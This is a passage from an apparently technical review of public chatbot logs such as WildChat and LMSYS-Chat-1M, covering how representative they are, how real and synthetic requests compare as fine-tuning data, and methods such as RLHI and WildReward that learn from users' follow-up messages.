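| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. The drop may be small partly because the categories are broad. "Technology" covers both a student's first Python program and a question about a broken printer, so two datasets can match on technology while containing different requests. Suh and Chang also matched each set of categories separately, so the combinations could still differ. For example, health questions could ask for advice in one dataset and for an essay in the other.

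They also tried the reverse, ignoring the labels and choosing conversations that the classifier rated equally typical of either dataset. This removed most of the difference in categories. For LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the gap in the purposes of requests fell from about 13 points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected from chance. The classifier had evidently detected most of the differences that the labels describe, and a good deal that the labels don't cover.

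This is strong evidence that the datasets differ, so similar topic percentages don't necessarily mean similar users. It doesn't show which dataset is most typical, because none of the seven is a random sample of chatbot use. A classifier can recognise a typical dataset as easily as a strange one if the others differ from it.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of choosing to share. ShareChat and ShareGPT both consist of conversations that users chose to publish, but the classifier told them apart 86.8% of the time, more often than it told WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareChat covers five products and runs to October 2025, whereas ShareGPT contains early ChatGPT conversations, so the products and dates may matter as much as the decision to share.

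### The logs are getting old

LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. The first WildChat release ends in April 2024, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of its conversations. The newer WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but much of its later part comes from scripts. *sharetrawl* has 104,778 conversations from 2026, but it contains only what people chose to share.

ChatGPT's users and their requests have changed a lot in the meantime. Between July 2024 and September 2026, according to Rijo, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of requests, and programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and the share of requests from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. Some of the programming may have moved to Codex, which the figures exclude. Even so, a log that matched ChatGPT use perfectly in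 2024 would be badly out of date now.

New features create new requests too. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that media use rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. WildChat's text-only interface could not have recorded people editing photographs. Follow-up messages probably become outdated as well, since a user who corrected GPT-3.5 in 2023 was often reacting to a mistake that a current model would not make.

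A log's age may still matter less than how it was collected, at least over a year or so. The two WildChat releases come from the same service at mostly different times, and they were the hardest pair for Suh and Chang's classifier to tell apart. But their test excluded non-English conversations and repeated templates, so it could have missed some changes over time.

### Is a biased log still closer to real use than invented data?

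Someone could accept all of this and still argue that WildChat is better than every alternative. Its users may be unusually technical, but they at least wanted something from the chatbot.

Another of Suh and Chang's experiments provides a partial test. They fine-tuned copies of a small model to predict what users write, one copy per dataset, and gave each copy a short summary of the user's goal. They then measured how well each copy predicted users in the other datasets. The perplexities for the six logs are as follows, with lower numbers better:

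| Log being predicted | Trained on the same log | Trained on another log | Trained on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.41 | 6.53–6.71 | 7.05 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 6.36 | 6.70–6.92 | 7.38 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.43 | 6.14–6.22 | 6.72 |
| Arena | 5.75 | 6.06–6.26 | 6.80 |
| ShareChat | 7.33 | 8.28–8.40 | 9.07 |
| ShareGPT | 5.62 | 6.02–6.14 | 6.48 |

For predicting any of the logs, every other log was better training data than HH-RLHF, which contains the conversations of paid workers. This is good evidence for the reply, because the logs have quite different biases. But HH-RLHF is only one crowdsourced dataset, and some of its workers had instructions to provoke the model. Volunteers with freer instructions might do better. The test also compares public logs only with other public logs, so it can't reveal whether they all lack the same people, such as those who would never use an unfamiliar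 website or publish a conversation.

The experiment included no generated data, but Zhao and colleagues' coverage test did. In that test, the model trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's opening requests better than the one trained on Alpaca. Language can't explain much of this, since ShareGPT is mostly in English. Alpaca is a weak comparison, though, because its requests are very short and come from an early model, text-davinci-003.

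Generated data has one advantage, because a developer can choose the proportions. If 28% of ChatGPT requests ask for practical guidance, the developer can generate that share, whereas WildChat's proportions depend on who happened to use its chatbot. But the matching experiment suggests that choosing the proportions would achieve little, because the logs remained easy to tell apart after their topics matched. A developer could also correct WildChat's topics by giving more weight to the kinds of request it has too few of.

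Correcting for differences in who the users are is much harder. WildChat records countries and browsers but not age, sex or occupation, so researchers can't check whether it has too few older people or give more weight to the ones it includes. Rutgers University avoided this problem by recruiting people first and then asking for their past conversations, so its researchers can compare, for instance, how often mothers and fathers ask about a child's health. Its panel is still limited to people in the United States who were willing to take part, and the project publishes only totals, so other researchers can't use the conversations for training.

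## Do real requests make better training data than synthetic ones?

A dataset can misrepresent chatbot users and still be good for training a chatbot. A model may learn to write clear answers even if too few of the questions came from older people. A developer cares more about whether a model learns more from real requests than from requests that another model invented.

Most comparisons don't show whether real requests make better training data because they change several things at once. WildChat and Alpaca, for example, contain different requests, but different models also wrote the replies, and WildChat is about 20 times larger. If a model trained on WildChat does better, the cause could be the requests, the replies, the size of the dataset or the filtering. The replies seem the most likely cause, because the model learns to imitate them.

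To isolate the effect of the requests, researchers would take equal numbers of real and synthetic ones, put both sets through the same filter, and have one model answer them all. They would then fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on each set, with identical settings, and give both copies the same test. They would also need to repeat the experiment with other models, in case the result depends on the ones they chose. This works best for opening requests, because a user's later messages responded to the original replies and may make no sense after new ones.

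### Early results

OpenAI made one of the first comparisons in 2022. It had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, largely on requests that customers had sent to its earlier models. For comparison, it also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. Human raters clearly preferred InstructGPT's replies. But InstructGPT had also gone through preference training, and the raters were judging replies to customers' requests, which resembled its training data. The result is good evidence that academic tasks prepare a model poorly for customers' requests, but OpenAI did not test synthetic requests.

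In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues made a case for small datasets by fine-tuning a model, LIMA, on only 1,000 examples, most of them from online forums and how-to sites. They argued that a model learns almost everything it knows before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it how to present an answer. That argument doesn't establish where the examples should come from, but many of LIMA's questions came from people who wanted an answer and had asked other people rather than a chatbot.

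To show that WildChat was useful for training, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the conversations they had collected by mid-July 2023. They copied Vicuna's training settings so that they could compare the resulting model, WildLlama, directly with Vicuna. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10, WildLlama scored 6.35, Llama-2 Chat (Meta's chatbot of the same size) 6.26, and Vicuna 6.13. GPT-3.5 scored much higher, at 7.94.

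WildLlama's leads are small. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) ran MT-Bench five times for each of their models and found that the average score had a standard deviation of about 0.1. WildLlama's 0.09 lead over Llama-2 Chat could therefore easily be chance. Llama-2 Chat won more of the head-to-head comparisons between the two, helped by the preference training Meta had also given it. Against Vicuna, WildLlama won 31% of comparisons and lost 20%. But Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT, which is also a real log, so Zhao and colleagues were comparing one set of real conversations with another.

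The alternatives have improved a lot since then. Anyone can now download a model that writes better replies than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and researchers have found better ways to generate requests than Alpaca's method.

### Requests from an empty slot

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *MAGPIE* that a chat model will write a user's request if it isn't given one. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the request, then a marker that opens the model's turn. Xu and colleagues supplied only the first marker, and the model, which predicts what comes next, wrote a request. They then submitted this request to the same model in the usual way and saved the reply.

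Repeating this with some randomness produced 3 million pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Magpie-Air), at an estimated $0.12 per thousand pairs, and 1 million from the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct (Magpie-Pro), at an estimated $1.10 per thousand. One request is a question about what material to use to build a nest. Another is a description of a cup of coffee that seems to be two different colours, with a question about whether the chatbot has ever noticed this.

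Xu and colleagues report that Magpie works even for models whose developers excluded user messages from the training loss. They suspect these models retain some memory of the requests they saw in training. If so, Magpie's requests are less independent of real ones than they appear. Meta has not published Llama 3's fine-tuning data, which may well have included many requests from real people.

To compare Magpie with existing datasets, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the Llama-3-8B base model on each. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, and a GPT model judges whether the trained model's reply is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of wins, adjusted so that long replies don't gain an unfair advantage. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 difficult requests. Some of the results are as follows:

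| Training data | Requests | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (the method behind Alpaca) | Synthetic | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| UltraChat | Synthetic | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| ShareGPT | Real | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | Real | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | Synthetic | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Synthetic | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |

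Magpie beat both real logs by a wide margin. But WildChat beat every other dataset that Xu and colleagues tested for supervised fine-tuning, including GenQA, a synthetic set of almost 6.5 million conversations. Synthetic datasets evidently vary widely in quality. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated both the Self-Instruct set and Magpie-Air, yet a model trained on 100,000 Magpie-Air conversations scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2, nearly three times the score of one trained on the Self-Instruct set. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the seed examples that Self-Instruct needs, because its new requests tend to follow their patterns.

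Magpie's lead over WildChat could come from the replies, since Llama 3 wrote Magpie's and OpenAI's models wrote WildChat's. Xu and colleagues partly tested this by keeping the Magpie-Air requests but generating new replies with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is about as good as Llama-3-8B-Instruct or slightly weaker. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.7 to 15.0, almost the same as WildChat's 14.6. The Arena-Hard score fell only from 14.9 to 13.7, still far above WildChat's 8.7.

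Xu and colleagues conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the replies. The Arena-Hard result supports this, but on AlpacaEval 2 Magpie lost nearly all of its lead with the new replies. Magpie also had no clear advantage on seven academic tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where WildChat and Magpie-Air both averaged 62.3 and Magpie-Pro averaged 61.6.

### One set of requests, many sets of replies

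Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, measured the effect of the replies more directly. They kept WildChat's requests and had more than 50 open models answer them, which took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They then fine-tuned copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 250,000 conversations each. The requests came from the same source every time, and only the model that had written the replies differed:

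| Model that wrote the replies | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 30% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 30% |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 6.05 | 32% |

On AlpacaEval 2, training on the best replies produced a score three times as high as training on the worst. That 28-point difference is more than twice the gap between WildChat and Magpie-Pro in Xu and colleagues' test. The two papers' scores are not strictly comparable, but the choice of reply model alone could clearly account for a gap as large as the one Xu and colleagues found.

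A bigger or better model doesn't necessarily write better training data. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, came last. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are essentially tied on AlpacaEval 2, but the models trained on their replies scored 41.0 and 24.9 respectively. Feuer and Hegde think the difference is largely due to presentation. Fine-tuned models closely copied the formatting of the model they learned from. In 80 test replies, the model trained on Qwen's replies used bold text 808 times, while the one trained on Llama's used it 331 times. The automated judges also tended to describe the Qwen-trained model's replies as more comprehensive and detailed.

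The knowledge scores barely changed, which fits this explanation. Much of a chatbot's AlpacaEval 2 score may therefore reflect its style of answering, which it can learn from replies to almost any sensible set of requests. None of these tests measured whether users were more satisfied.

Base models may also learn better from replies written by models in their own family, as Feuer and Hegde found in a small experiment with Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Magpie had this advantage, because its Llama 3 base model learned from replies written by Llama 3. This could help explain why the score fell so far when Qwen replaced Llama. But family can't be the deciding factor, since the best replies for a Llama base model in the larger experiment came from Qwen.

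The quality of the replies also affects how many requests are worth having. When Feuer and Hegde increased the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations, average scores kept rising for three of the four sources of replies. The exception was WildChat's original replies, mostly from GPT-3.5, where the benefit soon tapered off. A developer who trains on the log exactly as Zhao and colleagues recorded it therefore gains less from its size. The gains from hundreds of thousands of examples with other replies go against a strict reading of LIMA.

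Feuer and Hegde took about 247,000 WildChat conversations with new replies by Qwen2.5-72B and added about 120,000 examples for knowledge and algebra. A model trained on this mixture did better on average across nine benchmarks than models trained on several established datasets, including one from the Magpie family. Magpie had beaten WildChat when WildChat had its original replies. Neither result is a fair test of the requests, because the replies differed too, and the mixture also included the knowledge and algebra examples.

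### Giving both kinds of request the same replies

Ma and colleagues came much closer. They began with LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed conversations flagged as toxic, kept each user's opening message and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 requests. They discarded the original replies and had two open models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, write new ones. Some Magpie datasets contain requests and replies written by these same two models, so comparing them with the LMSYS sets changes the source of the requests while keeping the models that write the replies the same.

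For the closest comparisons, Ma and colleagues also matched the number of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set and scored it on MT-Bench:

| Examples in each set | Model that wrote the replies | LMSYS requests | Magpie requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B for both | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B for both | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-405B for LMSYS, Llama-3.1-70B for Magpie | 6.54 | 6.40 |

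Real requests scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher than synthetic ones when the same model wrote the replies, a lead several times the usual variation between runs. The lead in the 300,000-example comparison is much smaller, and it is weak evidence about the requests because a larger model wrote the LMSYS replies.

This is the best evidence in favour of real requests for supervised fine-tuning, but part of the advantage could come from having more examples to choose from. Ma and colleagues had a model score the replies in the LMSYS data and kept the highest-scoring examples. For the smallest comparison, they kept 49,052 of about 453,000, roughly one in nine, but used every example in the Magpie set. The Magpie set may already have been filtered, though not necessarily as strictly. An advantage from selection would still be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't show that a typical real request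 is better.

The test may also favour LMSYS data, because some visitors to the LMSYS site may have tested its chatbots with questions from published benchmarks. Feuer and Hegde chose WildChat over LMSYS-Chat-1M partly because WildChat overlaps relatively little with common test sets. Any MT-Bench questions left among the LMSYS requests would give Ma and colleagues' models an unfair advantage. Repeating the experiment with WildChat's requests and a newer test would help rule this out.

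The result also didn't hold for every base model. Ma and colleagues tried four base models in a looser comparison, where the datasets differed in size and in the model that wrote the replies. LMSYS requests with replies from Llama-3.1-405B did better than a strong Magpie set on three of them. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which scored 6.49 with the real requests and 6.85 with Magpie. It did better with real requests on the opening questions (7.50 to 7.16) but much worse on the follow-ups (5.39 to 6.50). The Magpie set contained multi-turn conversations, while the LMSYS set contained only opening requests because Ma and colleagues had left out the later messages in the log. OLMo probably needed practice with follow-ups, which those messages could have provided.

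The replies affected scores more than the source of the requests did, even where real requests did better. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on LMSYS conversations with their original replies, and it scored 4.10. Keeping the best available reply to each repeated request raised the score only to 4.15, while using new replies from Llama-3.1-405B raised it to 6.82. That gain of about 2.7 points is roughly four times the advantage of real requests over Magpie's synthetic ones.

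The same approach worked in Japanese. Ma and colleagues translated the LMSYS requests with DeepL and had Gemma-2-27B answer them in Japanese. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench after training on this data, compared with 3.85 after training on synthetic Japanese data from GPT-4. The translated set was almost nine times larger and had different replies, so the requests may explain only part of the gain. The models also remained weak on questions about Japanese culture, and Ma and colleagues think improving this would require further training on ordinary Japanese text.

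### What open models keep from the logs

Developers of open models already treat requests and replies separately. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the data and methods that Ai2 used to turn base models into chatbots. For large datasets with replies from several models, such as WildChat, the team kept only the conversations with the best models. When a set of requests had no replies, or had replies only from a weaker model, the team used GPT-4o to write new ones.

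The finished Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 examples, and WildChat's GPT-4 conversations are one of many sources. Other teams have used the entire mixture. According to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), Moxin's developers used it for supervised fine-tuning of their small open model and then trained the model on Tülu 3's preference data, which also includes requests from WildChat. OLMo 2, a fully open model from Ai2, also had WildChat in its fine-tuning data. Real logs have therefore become a standard part of the training data for open chatbots, but they are only one source among many, and much of the rest is synthetic.

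Some researchers use a log only as a source of requests. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study of preference optimisation, used the same WildChat requests for every method it compared, and Qwen2.5-72B produced the judgements or model answers. The researchers kept only non-toxic English conversations of at most two turns, so the training data lacked much of what distinguishes WildChat from other datasets, such as its many languages and long conversations.

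### Real requests as seeds

Developers can combine real and synthetic data by having a language model write new requests based on real ones. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) did this in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, starting with about 4,000 requests that an automatic filter had selected from 20,000 in WildChat. They sorted these into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming, and repeatedly picked two requests from the same category. For each pair, a language model listed what the two had in common, then planned and wrote a similar request.

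The researchers had the model write 32 new requests for each pair and kept the highest-scoring one. To score a request, they generated several replies, rated each with a reward model and took the lowest rating. A confusing request will presumably get at least one bad reply, so this method favours requests that a model can answer reliably.

Yu and colleagues then compared these synthetic requests with WildChat's own, using 5,000 training pairs from each set and the same reward model to rate the replies. The synthetic requests led to better scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, whether or not the team had filtered the real ones. The team trained the models with preference optimisation, so the result may not apply to supervised fine-tuning. They also selected the synthetic requests more strictly, keeping one in 32 compared with about one in five for the filtered WildChat set, but the comparison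 is still fairer than most.

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) reported a similar result for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out longer tasks. They also started from real requests, in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each request, a language model worked out what sort of person might have sent it and invented a matching situation and background facts. Another model then played this person in a live conversation with an agent, revealing the facts gradually and correcting the agent's mistakes. This produced about 6,300 conversations.

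For comparison, Lv and colleagues built a training set of the same size from logs of real people using an agent. They kept the users' messages as a fixed script, a method they call replay. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on each set and scored it out of 100 on 138 tasks. The model scored 76.2 before fine-tuning, 75.6 after fine-tuning on the replay set, and 80.3 after fine-tuning on the synthetic conversations.

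Real data clearly did worse in this experiment, but the experiment didn't test opening requests alone. The replay script contains whole conversations, so a user's recorded correction may answer a mistake that the new agent never made. The simulated user, by contrast, can react to what the agent does. Lv and colleagues also designed the test themselves, with simulated users who reveal information gradually, much as they do in the synthetic training data. Of the 138 tasks, 110 are in Chinese. On held-out tasks from another benchmark, the synthetic training raised the score by only 1.4 points, from 68.9 to 70.3.

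Another of their experiments is more informative about real requests. They made a second synthetic set of the same size, but the model invented a person and then a request to suit them, instead of starting from a real request. Training on this set raised the score by 1.2 points, which could be chance, compared with 4.1 points for the set based on real requests. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (−1.6 to 4.2 and 1.9 to 6.4), so starting from real requests is probably better, but this is not certain.

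Examples from Lv and colleagues suggest that starting from a real request might help by producing a person with one complicated problem and a reason to keep asking about it. From a real request, the model generated a finance manager working on the purchase of an Irish company, who needed to compare taxes in three places and find out how to register with the Irish tax authority. Without one, it generated an estate agent with several unrelated concerns: a colleague's spreadsheet, some pharmaceutical shares and a client's deposit.

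### When real requests help

Real requests were better training data than Magpie's synthetic ones in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but worse than synthetic ones in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is that Magpie's model was given only an empty slot for the request, while Yu and colleagues' model was given two real requests each time. Lv and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, since their synthetic conversations helped much less when they weren't based on real requests. Real requests thus seem most valuable when the alternative is requests that a model generates without real examples.

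This makes a large log less necessary. Yu and colleagues needed only about 4,000 WildChat requests as seeds, less than half of one percent of the dataset. A bigger log gives a developer more requests to choose from and a better chance of finding some about unusual subjects or in less common languages, but most of WildChat's million conversations can be left out of the training set. The weak results of Self-Instruct suggest that the seeds must still be varied.

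Real requests are probably less useful for subjects where a program can check the answer. Magpie improved its model's weak mathematics by generating 150,000 more problems in mathematics, code and reasoning, without using any user logs. Yu and colleagues generated mathematics problems from 893 curated ones, and a model trained on the generated problems did better than one trained on the originals. A developer who wants a chatbot to handle cover letters, awkward emails and half-explained computer problems has more reason to start from a log, but should usually replace the logged replies before training on it.

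## What can a model learn from users' follow-up messages?

Replacing the old replies in a log also separates users' later messages from the replies they were responding to. This matters because a follow-up is often the only evidence of whether the user got what they wanted.

Follow-ups are also the hardest part of a log to invent, because each one depends on a particular reply and on what the user wanted. A user complains that an essay is too short only if the essay is short and they care about its length, so someone inventing the complaint has to guess what a real user would have minded. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), language models carried out the tasks from 1,000 real conversations and gave much more positive feedback than the real users had.

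Simulated feedback is also unrealistically clear. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared users' first reactions in a real log and a simulated one. A language model checked whether each reaction was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do about it. The first reaction passed in 97.0% of tasks in the simulated log, compared with 50.4% in the real one. Matching the two logs by type of task barely narrowed the gap.

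Learning from follow-ups assumes, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) states, that users who comment on a reply are on average trying to get a better one next. There are plenty of exceptions. A follow-up may move on to the next part of the task, or the user may have changed their mind.

### From counting replies to reading them

The simplest signal is whether the user replies. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes attempts to improve a chatbot using this and other signals, such as the length of the user's next message. Human judges preferred several of the resulting chatbots to the original. But the chatbot optimized only to get a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people are more likely to reply when provoked.

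Later methods use the meaning of the follow-up. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model itself labels past follow-ups as positive, neutral or negative, so the method doesn't need a stronger model. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) divides negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the reply left out. All of this feedback is implicit, because the user never clicks a rating.

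### How often do users give feedback?

Two studies used language models to count feedback in WildChat. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in multi-turn conversations. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sort 10,000 follow-ups. The published figures use different totals, so the middle column below recalculates the first study's figures without opening requests:

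| Type of message | Jin and colleagues: share of all user messages | Jin and colleagues: share of follow-ups | Peng and colleagues: share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | – | – |
| Retry with feedback, or negative feedback | 26.5% | 36.3% | 17% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% | 6.5% | No such category |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% | 1% |
| New request, or neutral | 40.4% | 55.4% | 82% |

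The gap is therefore wider than in the published figures, at 36% of follow-ups against 17%. The main reason is that Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback, such as pointing out a mistake, whereas Jin and colleagues counted any refinement of the earlier request. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. They treat the second question as feedback because it shows what the user wanted to know, but the user may have been happy with the first answer.

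GPT-4o's instructions probably raised the count too. They included the opening request and the later message but not the chatbot's reply, so GPT-4o could not check whether the reply had a problem. A message that stays on the original task can easily look like a retry, which may help explain why GPT-4o put 83% of messages after the fifth turn in that category.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled messages by hand and found far more feedback. In 34 WildChat conversations, they marked 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They used the four negative types above, which include rephrasing and asking for more information. The sample is very small, but it shows how much the figure depends on the definition. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their labels only 55% of the time when sorting messages into positive,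 negative and neither, so counts that rely on a weak model may be badly wrong.

Praise is rare in all three studies. Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfied users often leave without comment. Users who have given up also leave, and the two look the same in a log. Follow-up messages are therefore a much better record of failures than of successes.

### Rewriting the reply a user complained about

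Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a method that turns a user's complaint into a pair of replies for preference optimisation.

The team started with English conversations in WildChat and kept users who had between 3 and 100 conversations. Fewer than 3 would reveal little about a person, and more than 100 often came from a program. A language model then picked out the users who gave meaningful feedback. The team replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were going to train.

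For each retry with feedback, Llama received the original reply and the user's next message and wrote a revised reply. If the user had asked for statistics, for example, the revision would add some. The revision became the preferred reply and the original the rejected one.

The method also builds a profile of each user. A language model reads the user's messages from all their conversations and lists up to five points about how that person likes the chatbot to respond. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% concise ones, while the rest showed no clear preference. The prompt includes the profile during training, so the chatbot can learn to connect it with the kind of reply that person wants.

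The team then scores both replies with a reward model that is also given the profile, and discards the pair if the revision scores lower. It also removes pairs whose rejected reply is very short or very poor, since such replies often come from confusing requests.

Finally, the model trains on the remaining pairs. Call the conversation so far x, the profile p, the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. The probability that the model assigns to a reply is π, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The loss for one pair is:

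−log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p) ) ] )

The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The loss falls as the gap between them grows. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a given gap counts. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which it needs if training is to reduce the loss.)

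Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1. The gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.139, and σ of that is about 0.53, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.63.

A second version of RLHI works for requests that have no follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each request, and the reward model scores them based on the user's profile. The best and worst replies form a preference pair. In this version, users' complaints affect training only through the profile.

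### How much did the complaints help?

To test RLHI, Jin and colleagues chose 100 WildChat users and held back each one's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 model played the part of the user and chose between the trained model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of wins, with and without the profile in the trained model's prompt, alongside scores on the standard AlpacaEval 2 test:

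| Training | Wins without profile | Wins with profile | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| New replies written without seeing the complaint | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| RLHI, rewrites using the complaint | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without profiles | 47.9 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| RLHI, reward model with profiles | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.9 |

RLHI's rewrites raised the win rate from 32.5% to 54.9%, but most of that gain did not require the complaints. A model trained on new replies written without the complaints reached 47.3%. The complaints added about 6 to 8 points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2. Profiles also made little difference on AlpacaEval 2, which is unsurprising because its requests have no user history.

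Ten people also compared replies, and they preferred the two RLHI models to Llama without RLHI training 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the complete method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the complaints either.

The rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Many raw complaints are evidently poor guides to a better reply. The reward model that does the filtering learned from other people's preferences, so some of what RLHI seems to learn from WildChat's users may come from that model instead.

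Jin and colleagues also compared training data from 1,268 users with a similar amount from just 10. The larger group produced better results, and its advantage grew as they added data. Peng and colleagues found the same with reward models, where a dataset with ten times as many users worked better at every size they tried. This is one of the stronger arguments for logs over paid work, since a few workers wrote most of HH-RLHF. However, some of the benefit may have come from avoiding heavy users' repetitive requests rather than from the variety of people's opinions.

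RLHI also raised Llama's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8, but that experiment had no real users. The team took 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions that people had already marked step by step, and generated comments on them such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." A real user who needs help with a problem may not be able to find the faulty step.

### Turning follow-ups into scores

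RLHI learns from users' complaints about individual replies. Peng and colleagues instead used follow-ups to train WildReward, a reward model that can score replies to requests no user has commented on.

They first had gpt-oss-120b sort each follow-up into one of five categories: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It had to choose neutral when in doubt. They then recovered about 12,300 positive examples from the neutral group by looking for messages that closely resembled a positive one within two turns. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 examples, each with a conversation, a reply and a score from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

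The reward model learns to answer three questions about a reply: is its score above 1, above 2, and above 3? For each question, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The final reward is:

R = 1 + P(score above 1) + P(score above 2) + P(score above 3)

For example, if the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward would be 2.6. This approach uses the order of the categories without assuming that they are equally far apart, and it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same request.

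"Positive engagement" is the most questionable category. It includes relevant follow-up questions, on the theory that an interested user liked the answer. The question about hoods and social classes could well fall into this category, which would make the answer before it count as good, but RLHI treats that answer as the one to reject. Either reading could be right for a particular user, so a model may learn opposite lessons from the same message depending on who designed the labels.

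WildReward's results are mixed but respectable for a model trained without any human comparisons. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, beat all eight conventional reward models on two tests that emphasise factual correctness. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it beat only one of them. WildReward starts from Qwen3, a fairly recent model, so some of its success on the factual tests may come from Qwen3's knowledge rather than from what it learned from users.

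Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 requests from another dataset. Llama generated eight replies to each request during training, and WildReward selected the best and worst. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, selected the replies. When Llama generated all its replies before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Follow-ups can therefore help a model improve on new requests, but apparently only if it keeps generating new replies during training.

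### Comparing predictions with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models by self-distillation in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A model can often give a better answer once it has seen the user's complaint, and the training aims to make it give that better answer before the user complains. The method uses no rewritten replies, reward models or labels.

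The method runs the same model twice over a recorded reply. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that point (x). The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message (o), with an instruction to use it as a guide. Each run gives a probability for every token yᵢ in the reply. The learning signal is the difference between their logarithms:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

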